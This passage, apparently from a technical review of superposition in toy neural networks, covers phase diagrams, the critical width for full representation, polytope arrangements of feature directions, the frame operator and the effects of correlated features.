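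The best solution changes abruptly where two of these losses cross. For equally important features, the length of one of the two directions drops from full to zero as p rises past 0.57. The slope of the lowest loss with respect to p falls there from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call a transition with such a jump in slope first-order.

For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions. The network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the other two, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. They left out the triangle, in which all three share the plane. If the extra feature is the most important, pairing the other two gives a loss of p²/3, which doesn't depend on the extra feature's importance. An important feature therefore keeps its own dimension even when features are very rare, whereas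 in the network with two features and one dimension it has to share.

### An exact solution, a penalty and other activation functions

These calculations fix the weights in advance and compare a few candidates. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the case of two features in one dimension for all possible weights, but without a bias. He found that the best weights change smoothly with sparsity inside the antipodal region. For equally important features, the best squared length is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), which rises from 1 for very rare features to about 1.12 at p = 0.57. McGrath also found that some settings have two local minima. Near a boundary, gradient descent may reach the better one from far fewer starting points, so a trained network can end up with the solution that is best on the other side of the boundary.

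The exact solution contained an additional phase, which McGrath called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are important and often active, their vectors point the same way, each with a length of about 1/√2, and the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and outputting its mean value. McGrath's version has no bias and so can't output that mean, which raises the loss from dropping a feature to p/3. This is the only reason the confused solution is better than dropping a feature.

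Another small change to the training produces a further phase. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss for the network without a bias. The benefit of storing a feature shrinks in proportion to p, but the penalty does not, so when features are rare enough, the best network stores neither feature. If the penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, added to the total squared error, this happens below about p = 0.015 for equally important features.

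Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the original diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, followed this up with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension has Dᵢ = 1, each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and a dropped feature has 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. The values add up to at most m, so features share a limited total. If each additional fraction of a dimension helps a feature less than the last, the best division makes the marginal benefits equal across features; if it helps more, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

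Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a different task, in which a network must output a weighted sum of the squares of all the features. For strengths spread evenly around zero, sharing a dimension helps when p is below 0.6. Above 0.6, a feature goes from no dimension to a whole one in a first-order transition as its importance passes that of the others. Below 0.6, its share of a dimension grows smoothly from 0 to 1 as its importance increases, so the same small diagram contains both kinds of transition.

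They then trained networks with six features in three and in five dimensions, using a quadratic function, a ReLU and a GeLU (a smoothed version of the ReLU). On their own task, the diagrams had the same general shape with all three functions. On Elhage and colleagues' task, some aspects of the diagrams depended on the function, and the feature's share stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because of antipodal pairs. With three dimensions, features shared dimensions even when one feature was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, but with five they did not.

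The exact formulas for the quadratic task can be evaluated for any number of features n and dimensions m. When features are very rare, an extra feature gets its own dimension once it is (n − 1)/(m − 1) times as important as the others. This threshold is 2.5 for six features in three dimensions and 244 for a million features in 4,096, so it depends almost entirely on the number of features per dimension. If all features are equally important and sharing dimensions lowers the loss, each feature gets m/n of a dimension, and the network drops none of them at any width. The ReLU network behaves differently.

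### Ten thousand equal features

Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with n = 10,000 equally important and equally common features. They varied the width m and the average number of active features E. They started each network with a random vector of length one for every feature, so all features were represented at first.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups during training, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The direction vectors in one group had nearly equal lengths of order 1, and those in the other shrank almost to zero. The biases split in the same way. Which features a network dropped presumably depended on its random start and the order of the training data. Guo and colleagues call this split partial representation. As they increased the width, more features joined the first group, until the second was empty and all 10,000 vectors had nearly the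 same length, which they call full representation.

To count the represented features, they used

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

which equals k if k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero. The fraction r/n rose continuously with width and levelled off at 1. The number r was always larger than m, so even the networks that dropped most features stored the remaining ones in superposition.

Some features were missing in the smaller experiments too. In the network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found a cluster of features with zero dimensionality.

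### The critical width

The critical width, m*, is the smallest width at which the vector lengths form a single group. One can estimate it by comparing the loss from representing all features with the loss from dropping them all. Dropping them gives a loss of E⟨v²⟩ per input, which doesn't depend on m, where ⟨v²⟩ is the mean squared strength of an active feature. Representing them gives a loss of about 2 Var(v)(E²/m) ln(n/E), by the formula derived earlier from the variance of the interference.

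Now suppose the network represents a fraction ρ of the features. Only ρE of the active features then cause interference, and only ρE receive it, so the cost of representation shrinks by a factor of ρ²:

L = 2 Var(v) (E²/m) ln(n/E) ρ² + E⟨v²⟩(1 − ρ)

The best ρ is proportional to m, and it reaches 1 at

m* = 4 (Var(v)/⟨v²⟩) E ln(n/E)

If we instead set the loss from representing every feature equal to the loss from dropping every feature, we get half this width. That comparison leaves out the noise that the last feature added also puts on all the others.

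When strengths are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Var(v)/⟨v²⟩ is 1/4 and the formula reduces to m* = E ln(n/E). For E = 50 and n = 10,000, m* is 265. The trained networks represented every feature at a width of 350, so the estimate is about right, though it may be a little low. Compressed sensing requires the same width, up to a constant, to recover E active features.

Putting the best ρ back into L gives the loss on each side of the transition:

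below m*: L ≈ E⟨v²⟩(1 − m/(2m*))

above m*: L ≈ E⟨v²⟩ m*/(2m)

Well below m*, the loss is proportional to E and close to that of a network that always outputs zero. Well above m*, it follows the law derived earlier, falling as 1/m and growing roughly as E². Guo and colleagues confirmed both patterns in trained networks. At m* the two expressions have the same value and slope, and only the curvature jumps. In this approximation the transition is therefore continuous, unlike in the one-dimensional network, where two losses cross.

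The factor in front of E ln(n/E) is uncertain. The derivation assumes that ln(n/E) is large, but it is only 5.3 for E = 50. The derivation also predicts that m* is zero when all active features have the same strength and grows as the strengths become more varied, but in the trained networks m* shrank. Guo and colleagues therefore rely on the formula only for how m* grows with E and n, and state that the factor is of order one. A fuller numerical version of their theory reproduces the effect of varied strengths. When they divided the width by E ln(n/E), the transitions for different values of E lined up.

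*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) tested a related critical width in toy networks with 10 to 40 features. The predicted losses had a correlation of 0.93 with the measured ones but were off by 94% on average.

### Unequal firing rates

When some features fire more often than others, the network drops the rarest first. Guo and colleagues made the firing probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε), and trained networks with an average of 10 active features. As ε grew, the critical width rose because the rarest features were worth representing only in a wider network. The loss still fell because common features took up more of the space. The critical width also rose when the number of active features varied more from input to input.

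The two groups remain distinct only while the firing probabilities are not too unequal, and Guo and colleagues put the limit at about ε = 1. With ε = 2, the lengths varied continuously from common to rare features even in narrow networks, and no clear line separated represented features from dropped ones.

The experiments could test such steep distributions only with few active features, because no probability can exceed 1. With 10,000 features and E = 50, ε must stay below 0.70. The same constraint applies to language models. If the firing probabilities of ten million features were exactly proportional to 1/i, no more than about 17 could be active on average. A model with 100 active features must have a flatter distribution, at least among its most common features. It could still have a steep tail of rare features, but the experiments don't cover that combination.

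### How the two diagrams fit together

The small and large diagrams show different cuts through the same set of conditions.

| | Two features in one dimension | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Importance of one feature; firing probability | Width; average number of active features |
| Features per dimension | 2 | Varies with width |
| Possible outcomes | Feature dropped, in an antipodal pair, or with its own dimension | Some features dropped, or all represented |
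| Transition | First-order | Continuous |

The large diagram has no region where each feature has its own dimension, because its features are too rare. Guo and colleagues show this by starting with m features in perpendicular directions and adding one more, opposite an existing feature. Adding it removes an error proportional to p and introduces one proportional to p², from the two opposite features being active together. The same comparison decides between an antipodal pair and a dropped feature in the one-dimensional network. With strengths spread evenly from zero, the pair again has the lower error whenever p is below 0.57. In the main runs p was 0.005, so all of these networks lie well inside the antipodal region of the small diagram.

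In that region, the one-dimensional network stores both of its features, but the wide networks drop features because they have many more per dimension. At a width of 100, for example, there are 100 features for each dimension, and the interference from representing them all would outweigh the benefit. The small diagrams do not vary this ratio, so they cannot show the transition between partial and full representation.

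The transition also looks continuous only for the network as a whole. Below the critical width, each feature has a vector of either ordinary length or almost zero length. Increasing the width moves features from one group to the other, a few at a time. With 10,000 features, each feature that moves changes r/n by only 0.0001. Strictly speaking, a sharp transition at m* exists only in the limit of infinitely many features. In repeated runs, Guo and colleagues found no peak in the variation of the loss around m*, although the theory of continuous transitions suggests there might be one.

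### A replication at 20 dimensions

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained intermediate-sized networks with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. The networks with 20 features served as a check, since each feature can have its own dimension. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and 82% at p = 0.01. When Bal trained the same networks for 8,000 steps, the effect disappeared and the loss fell to almost zero. The effect came from unfinished training, since rare features appear in few training batches and their directions take longer to settle.

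This makes it important to check that the large networks finished training. Guo and colleagues trained theirs for 30,000 steps on batches of 10,000 inputs, so at p = 0.005 each feature was active about 1.5 million times. Training for 50,000 steps did not change the results. In a language model with ten million features, 100 of them active on each token, the average feature would occur ten million times in a trillion tokens. Much rarer features might still be missing because the model has not yet learned them, even if it has room for them.

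Bal found that when a network had more features than dimensions, no feature had its own dimension at p = 0.2 or lower. The figures for denser data are less reliable. At p = 1, Bal's table lists all 40 features in a 20-dimensional network as having their own dimensions, which is impossible. The paper's formula for Dᵢ divides by ‖Wᵢ‖² once too often, so a dropped feature with a tiny leftover vector can get a value of 1.

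The same formula affects Bal's most unusual result, for 160 features at p = 0.01. Every feature had a squared length of about 1.40, but Bal's measure gave a dimensionality of 0.08, below the threshold for counting a feature as represented. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether it is a separate phase. With the original definition, the dimensionality is about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would have if all 160 shared the 20 dimensions equally. This looks like the full representation seen in the larger networks. The critical width formula is consistent with this, since E = 1.6 and n = 160 give m* of about 7, well below 20.

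### Rough estimates for other networks

The same formula gives a rough estimate of where the 400-feature, 30-dimensional network changes from partial to full representation. Elhage and colleagues plotted the network's results for data ranging from dense to sparse. The estimates below set the prefactor to one.

| Firing probability p | Active features E | Estimated m* | Prediction for 30 dimensions |
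|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 129 | Partial |
| 0.1 | 40 | 92 | Partial |
| 0.05 | 20 | 60 | Partial |
| 0.02 | 8 | 31 | Close to the transition |
| 0.01 | 4 | 18 | Full |

According to this estimate, the network drops some of its features unless each fires on fewer than about one input in 50. If the prefactor is 1.3, as the trained networks with E = 50 suggest, the threshold is about one in 75.

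The formula cannot reproduce the most striking result of that experiment, that the network stored two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity. In partial representation, the formula predicts 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, which is never less than 2.7. The network stored two per dimension by using antipodal pairs, which depend on exactly how a few directions are arranged, and the Gaussian approximation leaves out that arrangement. The formula also assumes that E and m are both large, which is doubtful at E = 8 and m = 30.

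A language model is closer to the limit in which the formula was derived. If 100 features are active on average, m* is about 920 for one million features and 1,150 for ten million, well below widths of 4,096 or 7,168. A model with 4,096 dimensions and ten million features would fall below the transition only if the prefactor were more than 3.6. So if language models were otherwise like the toy model, they would be in full representation.

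The result depends much more on E than on n. Multiplying n by ten raises m* by only a quarter, but doubling E nearly doubles it. With 4,096 dimensions, the transition comes at about 540 active features if there are one million features in total, and at about 400 if there are ten million. Sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B had 50 to 150 active entries per token, so the true number of active features would have to be several times larger to reach the transition. The transition would be closer if the number of active features varied more or if features fired at unequal rates.

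All of these estimates also treat features as equally important, while the small diagrams show that importance can decide whether a network keeps a feature. The cost comparison can be extended to one extra feature of importance I among many of importance 1. Representing it reduces its own error in proportion to I, but the noise it causes in the others does not depend on I. If the network has to give it either a full-length vector or none, it is worth representing when

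I > m*/(2m − m*)

With m = 4,096 and the values of m* above, the threshold is between 0.13 and 0.16. A language model could therefore be wide enough to represent ten million equally important features and still drop features that are less than about a sixth as important as the rest.

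## Polytopes and other arrangements of feature directions

The phase diagrams show how many features a network stores, but not how it arranges their directions. Small networks often arrange them in a regular shape such as a pentagon. Polygons, solids such as the tetrahedron, and their counterparts in higher dimensions are all called polytopes. The claim that matters for language models is that features form small symmetrical groups in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different groups never interfere with one another. This is narrower than the claim that features form a polytope, which is true of almost any set of directions because the tips of the vectors are the corners of some shape.

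### Five shapes in thirty dimensions

Feature dimensionality, Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², helps to recognise such groups. For directions of length one, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps, including the feature's overlap of 1 with itself:

antipodal pair: 1/(1 + 1²) = 1/2

triangle: 1/(1 + 2 × 0.5²) = 2/3

pentagon: 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5

Each result is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The same holds for the tetrahedron and for the square antiprism, whose vertices form two parallel squares, one rotated 45 degrees from the other.

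| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ | Most negative overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | −0.80 |

Elhage and colleagues found all five in their network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, trained on data ranging from dense to sparse. As the data became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature, m/Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖², plateaued at 1 and at 1/2 instead of falling steadily. When they computed Dᵢ for each feature separately, the values clustered at the five fractions in the table and at 0, for dropped features. They also drew graphs linking any two features with a non-zero overlap, and the features formed small separate groups. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI independently reproduced these experiments,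 so the clusters don't come from a bug in one team's code.

The number of dimensions per feature stays at 1/2 for a long time because antipodal pairs are the densest arrangement in which no feature directions overlap positively. Pentagons and square antiprisms store more features per dimension, but some of their feature directions overlap positively.

Elhage and colleagues connected the shapes to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere spread out to minimise their mutual repulsion. If a fixed number of features have vectors of length one, there is no bias, and one feature is active at full strength, the loss depends on the arrangement only through the sum of ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over pairs of features. Minimising this sum also means spreading points over a sphere, but with a different formula for the repulsion.

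The sphere in this analogy is in 30 dimensions, yet the shapes are familiar from one, two and three. The clusters suggest why. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If its corners shared three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5. The networks had no cluster at 3/5, but they did have clusters at 2/3 and 1/2, the values for a triangle and an antipodal pair, which form a bipyramid when placed in perpendicular subspaces. Mathematicians call this way of joining shapes a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that high-dimensional solutions are often tegum products of shapes with one, two or three dimensions. Networks might learn these products because they limit how many features can interfere at once.

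They also wrote that the structure seemed "too elegant to be true". The large networks of Cowsik and colleagues support that caution, because their individual overlaps look like noise. The Lyapunov ratio fell towards zero in those networks, whereas it lies between 0.54 and 1 for the five shapes and stays in that range when any number of them are joined in perpendicular subspaces.

### Polygons and the difficulties of two dimensions

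The clearest pictures of polytopes come from networks with two dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues found much harder to train than networks with three. Gradient descent rarely moves from one shape to another, so they had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. A single training run often ends in a worse solution than the polygons they show.

The arrangement of features in larger networks also changes abruptly during training. In one run where all the features ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionalities of individual features jumped between values and sometimes swapped, while the loss dropped suddenly.

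The pentagon depends on its features having similar frequencies. In a network with five features and p = 0.05, Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of the five fired. When it fired more often, the other directions moved away from it, and when it fired less often, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution represented only the other four features, as two antipodal pairs. In text, some features are thousands of times more common than others, so a pentagon would last only if it happened to group five unrelated features with similar frequencies.

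In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained two-dimensional networks on 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001. They used fixed training sets of different sizes, whereas the original experiments generated new data throughout. With small training sets, the networks memorised the examples, whose activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The feature directions formed no clear pattern. They formed a pentagon only when the training set had thousands of examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the work and found that the switch happened once each feature appeared about ten times in the training set.

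Even then, the pentagon held only five of the 10,000 features. An average input had ten active features but almost never two from the pentagon, so the pentagon survived because the network barely represented the other 9,995. The dimensionality of the pentagon's features was also noticeably below 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the combined effect of the other features' tiny vectors. If those vectors point in random directions, they need to be only 0.85% as long as the pentagon's to lower the value from 0.40 to 0.35.

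The results also depended on the random starting weights, though Henighan and colleagues reported that this sensitivity was much weaker with more than three dimensions. Some of the difficulty of training two-dimensional networks therefore disappears at widths far smaller than those of language models.

Theoretical work has also concentrated on two dimensions. In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied polygons in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, assuming exactly one active feature per input. Under that assumption, the features in a polygon never interfere with one another's true signals, which makes polygons look better than they would if many features were active.

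### The frame operator

A more general theory of these shapes comes from Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*. Its central object is the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = Σᵢ WᵢWᵢᵀ

F is an m × m matrix, whereas the matrix of overlaps, WᵀW, has one row and one column per feature. Renumbering the features reorders the rows and columns of WᵀW but leaves F unchanged.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the third axis. F stretches every vector in the plane by a factor of 3/2 and every vector along the axis by a factor of 2. These factors are the eigenvalues of F, and the plane and the axis are the corresponding eigenspaces. The reciprocals of the eigenvalues are the dimensionalities of the features, 2/3 each for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 each for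 heads and tails.

For an arbitrary matrix W, a feature's vector can have parts in several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues record what fraction of its squared length lies in each, and call this its spectral measure. If λ̄ᵢ is the average of the eigenvalues weighted by these fractions, then

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ̄ᵢ

The dimensionalities add up to at most m, and the network's capacity is saturated when they add up to exactly m. The main theorem is that saturation forces every feature into a single eigenspace. The proof is short. When the vectors span all m dimensions, F has an inverse, and the quantities ℓᵢ = WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ add up to m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

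‖Wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (WᵢᵀFWᵢ)(WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ)

The first factor on the right is the denominator of Dᵢ, so Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ. If the Dᵢ also add up to m, every Dᵢ must equal its ℓᵢ. Equality holds only when FWᵢ is a multiple of Wᵢ, so Wᵢ lies in a single eigenspace of F.

The features then divide into groups, one for each eigenvalue. The groups are perpendicular to each other, and each forms a tight frame in its own subspace. Shi and colleagues credit this description of saturated networks to Scherlis and colleagues (2022). Ivanov and colleagues add the link to the eigenvalues of F and a method for identifying the shape of a group from the symmetries of its overlaps.

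They tested the theory in 3,200 training runs of toy networks with 1,024 identical features, covering 32 widths from 16 to 512, 50 levels of sparsity (p from 1 down to 0.01) and two random seeds. The dimensionalities added up to nearly m throughout. Each feature lay mostly in one eigenspace when the data was denser, as the theorem predicts, but was more spread out across eigenspaces when the data was sparser.

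Ivanov and colleagues argue that spectral measures can describe the weights of any network. But they confirmed saturation only in toy models, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly measured whether features in larger models lie in single eigenspaces. They attribute the tidiness of their results mainly to the toy model being an autoencoder, whose training depends on W only through the overlaps between feature directions.

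### Saturation without small shapes

It is tempting to conclude that a saturated network must consist of polytopes, but random directions nearly saturate a network too. A random unit vector has a mean squared overlap of 1/m with each of the n − 1 others, so

Dᵢ ≈ 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m)

which is about 1/(1 + n/m). Adding this up over all features gives m × n/(n + m − 1). For the 1,024 features in the experiment, random directions would reach 98.6% of the maximum in 16 dimensions, 89% in 128 and 67% in 512. For the 400-feature network the figure is 93%, and for the larger Llama dictionary, if its directions were random, it would be 97%. Near-saturation is therefore evidence of careful arrangement only when m is a sizeable fraction of n, which is the opposite of the case that matters for language models.

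The theorem also requires exact saturation. In the random example with 16 dimensions, the eigenvalues of F range from roughly 49 to 81, and each feature has components in all 16 eigenspaces. The total is still within 1.4% of the maximum because the eigenvalues are fairly similar.

Exact saturation doesn't imply small groups either. If all the features together form one tight frame, F scales every vector by the same factor, so the whole space is a single eigenspace and the theorem holds trivially. Guo and colleagues trained networks with equal-length vectors that nearly formed a tight frame, yet the interference in the narrower networks was close to Gaussian.

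The frame operator, F = WWᵀ, can be the same for a network whose features form small shapes and one in which every feature overlaps slightly with all the others. For example, any tight frame of 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions gives F = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. The vectors could form 30 antipodal pairs, or each could overlap slightly with all the others. These arrangements differ only in the individual overlaps, which are the entries of WᵀW.

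F also does not depend on the sign of an overlap, because reversing a vector leaves WᵢWᵢᵀ unchanged. Two features have the same F, and a dimensionality of 1/2 each, whether their directions are opposite or identical. In a network with a ReLU, opposite directions work well for rare features, but identical directions make the two features indistinguishable. Identifying antipodal pairs from a cluster at 1/2 therefore also requires checking that the overlaps are negative.

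Intermediate values are similarly ambiguous. Three directions in a triangle plus two perpendicular directions in the same plane form a tight frame, and all five have a dimensionality of 2/5, as in a pentagon. Ivanov and colleagues note that a tight frame does not determine a shape, except for simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts with one more corner than dimensions).

### When small shapes have the lower loss

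The interference formulas let us compare antipodal pairs to almost random directions. The result depends on p and the number of features per dimension, not on width alone.

With two features per dimension and p = 0.01, pairs give an average squared error per feature of p²/6, or about 0.000017. For scattered directions, the Gaussian approximation gives about 0.000084, five times as much. A wide network would therefore do better with pairs in this case, just as a narrow one does. A pair makes errors only when both of its features are active, while a scattered feature receives some noise every time it is active, because some other feature is nearly always active too.

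Suppose there are 32 features per dimension and p = 0.0004, as in the larger Llama dictionary. Pairs can hold only a sixteenth of the features, so the model must drop the rest, and the average error is about 0.31p per feature. Scattered directions hold all the features with an average error of about 0.015p, a twentieth as much. Denser shapes barely help, since even square antiprisms have room for only a twelfth of the features.

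The 400-feature network lies between these two cases. It can either store 60 features in pairs or scatter the feature directions, storing whatever number of features gives the lowest loss. By the same approximation, the two options have about the same loss at p = 0.1. At p = 0.05, scattering about 160 directions gives a loss roughly 8% lower than pairing. These figures are rough because 30 dimensions are too few for the Gaussian approximation to be accurate, and the comparison leaves out pentagons and antiprisms. But they suggest that even this network should stop forming small shapes once its features are rare enough.

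Bal's network with 160 features in 20 dimensions supports this. Its feature dimensionality of about 0.11 is far below the 3/8 of a square antiprism, so small shapes had already disappeared at this width. Width matters indirectly, because a language model has to store many rare features in each dimension, and because the Gaussian approximation improves as more features are active.

### Other losses and activation functions

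The shapes also depend on how heavily the loss penalizes nonzero outputs for inactive features. When only one feature is active, overlaps between feature directions affect the toy model's loss only through those outputs. If the loss counted only active features, the angles between directions would not affect the loss on such inputs.

A hundred directions evenly spaced around a circle would then be a perfect solution for a network with two dimensions, even without a ReLU. Neighbouring directions would overlap by 0.998, so the neighbours of an active feature would have readings almost as high as its own. The active feature would still have the highest reading, which is enough for a later step that only picks out the strongest feature. The arrangement would be useless for a step that depends on which features are absent. If several features were active at once, the highest reading could belong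 to an inactive feature.

Changing the task can remove small polytopes even when false readings still increase the loss. In the task that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, features take positive and negative values equally often, so reversing any feature's direction does not change the loss, and negative overlaps have no advantage over positive ones. Shi and colleagues report that the quadratic network favours one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network forms smaller polytopes.

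Language models are trained to predict text rather than reconstruct features, so how much a false reading hurts the prediction depends on what later layers do with it. Some features might matter only when they are the strongest of a group, while others might need accurate values. The toy model applies the same kind of penalty to errors in every feature, and its polytopes depend on that choice.

### How to tell polytopes from scattered directions

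In a wide network, each feature's most negative overlap would be the clearest evidence of these shapes. All five give every feature at least one partner with an overlap of −1/3 or below. Among random directions in 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of that size is 21 standard deviations from zero, so it would essentially never occur by chance. If most features had such partners and their other overlaps were close to zero, the network's features would form small groups. This test would miss larger simplices because their negative overlaps are weaker, but they store barely more than one feature per dimension.

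One could also measure how much of a feature's total squared overlap with other features comes from its few largest overlaps. In a pentagon, four overlaps account for all of it. For 130,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the ten largest overlaps of a typical feature account for only about 0.1%. The Lyapunov ratio measures something similar less directly, and Cowsik and colleagues reported it for the worst row of each network, so a single unusual feature can determine the reported value.

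In a language model, both measurements rely on estimated directions, usually from a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder splits one feature into several similar entries, their directions will have large positive overlaps that don't reflect how the model arranges unrelated features. Strong negative overlaps are the better test because splitting is less likely to produce them. A few would not be enough to support the polytope account, since related features might point in opposite directions for other reasons. The account predicts that nearly every stored feature has a strong negative overlap with another, even when the two are unrelated.

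## Features that occur together

Almost every result so far assumes that features fire independently. In their main experiments, Elhage and colleagues decided separately for each feature whether it was active, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that later toy models also treat features as independent. Features in text are not independent. A passage that mentions Christmas is much more likely than average to mention December, and a single word is never both "Monday" and "Tuesday".

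If independent features are also equally common and equally important, swapping the directions of any two leaves the loss unchanged, so the theory can predict how large the overlaps will be but not which features will overlap. The few results that allow for dependence don't change this. Guo and colleagues varied how many features are active at once, but treated all sets of the same size alike. The guarantees that hold for every input don't assume independence, but covering the worst case limits them to about √m active features.

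### Four interfering features

A small example shows how the formula for the variance of the interference goes wrong. Suppose four other features interfere with the readout of the feature "Christmas". Each has a dot product of 0.1 or −0.1 with the "Christmas" direction and fires on 5% of inputs, always at strength 1. The formula adds up the mean squares, which gives 4 × 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.002.

If the four features always fire together, each still fires on 5% of inputs and the average number of active features is the same, so the formula still gives 0.002. But if all four dot products are positive, the interference is 0.4 whenever the group fires, and its mean square is 0.008. If two are positive and two are negative, the contributions cancel and there is no interference.

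Finally, suppose all four dot products are positive and "Christmas" is active on exactly the same inputs as the group. The interference of 0.4 then occurs only when "Christmas" is active. If the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6, the readout is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it isn't. The readout has no error, even though the mean square of the interference is four times what the formula predicts.

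When k features always fire together, the mean square can be anywhere from zero to k times the formula's value, and adding dimensions does not narrow this range.

Correlation between features matters little if their directions are unrelated to which features occur together. For random directions, the extra terms are negative as often as positive, so the formula remains correct on average over features. Correlation matters after training because training can determine which overlaps are positive.

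### Correlated and anticorrelated toy features

Elhage and colleagues ran a few experiments with dependent features. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero for a given input, although their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first describes networks with two dimensions, trained on two sets of two features. When the features within each set were correlated, the networks put them in perpendicular directions. When they were anticorrelated, the networks put them in opposite directions.

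The expected errors for two features that share one dimension show why. The table assumes that each feature fires with probability p, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there is no bias. In the last column, the model reconstructs each feature as the average of the two strengths.

| | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0 | p/3 |
| Independent | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
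| Always active together | p/3 | p/12 |

Representing two features as an antipodal pair, which point in opposite directions along one dimension, causes no error if the features never occur together, but is no better than dropping one of them if they always do. Perpendicular directions cause no error in either case but need a second dimension.

Two dimensions don't have enough room to keep the members of all three correlated pairs perpendicular without other drawbacks. The trained networks arranged the six directions as a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side, 60 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form a hexagon. The positive overlap within a correlated pair is useful because whenever one member is active, the other should have a positive reading too. If the directions have a squared length of 2/3, features with strengths a and c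 are read as (2a + c)/3 and (a + 2c)/3. When one pair is active alone, the squared error averages 0.056, including the false readings in neighbouring features. Giving each pair a single shared direction would raise it to 0.083.

Networks use the shared direction when features are common enough, which Elhage and colleagues call collapse. The network keeps the pair's principal component, (a + c)/√2, which is the combination that varies most, and discards the difference between the two strengths. None of the three pairs had collapsed at p of 0.05 or below. One had collapsed at p between about 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. Collapse adds an error proportional to p but reduces the errors from two pairs being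 active at once, which grow as p², so it lowers the total error only when p is large.

A larger network had ten dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features. Within each set, the directions were nearly perpendicular, which Elhage and colleagues call a "local almost-orthogonal basis". In a similar network with two sets of three features in three dimensions, training often ended with each feature opposite a member of the other set. If the ten-dimensional network does the same, it makes errors only when both sets are active. Its expected error is then 10p²/3, the same as for 20 independent features in antipodal pairs. If the antipodal pairs were inside the sets, the error would be 10p/3, which is 20 times as large at p = 0.05.

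In principle, this arrangement also works at the width of a language model. The algebraic construction described earlier consists of groups of perpendicular directions. If each group represented a set of features that occur together, the active features would not interfere with one another, though they would still cause false readings in the other groups. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks have this structure, researchers could analyse a narrow range of inputs as if there were no superposition. But real features belong to many overlapping sets, and it is unclear whether training could find a good compromise.

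### Interference that reinforces the signal

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto, Edward Stevinson and colleagues at Imperial College London replaced the made-up features with words from real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. They trained the original toy model on about 1.6 million of these inputs and compared it with a version without the ReLU.

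Interference between nearly independent features carries no information about whether the feature being read is active, so the network can only filter it out. When features are strongly correlated, interference can supply part of the correct answer. Whether it can supply the whole answer depends on the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of features varies together. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent patterns of variation in the data. For example, 12 words that occur only in six fixed pairs have a covariance matrix of rank 6.

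If the rank is at most m, then m dimensions can hold every pattern, and even a network without a ReLU reconstructs every input exactly. With each feature measured from its average, the interference in feature i is then

ηᵢ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

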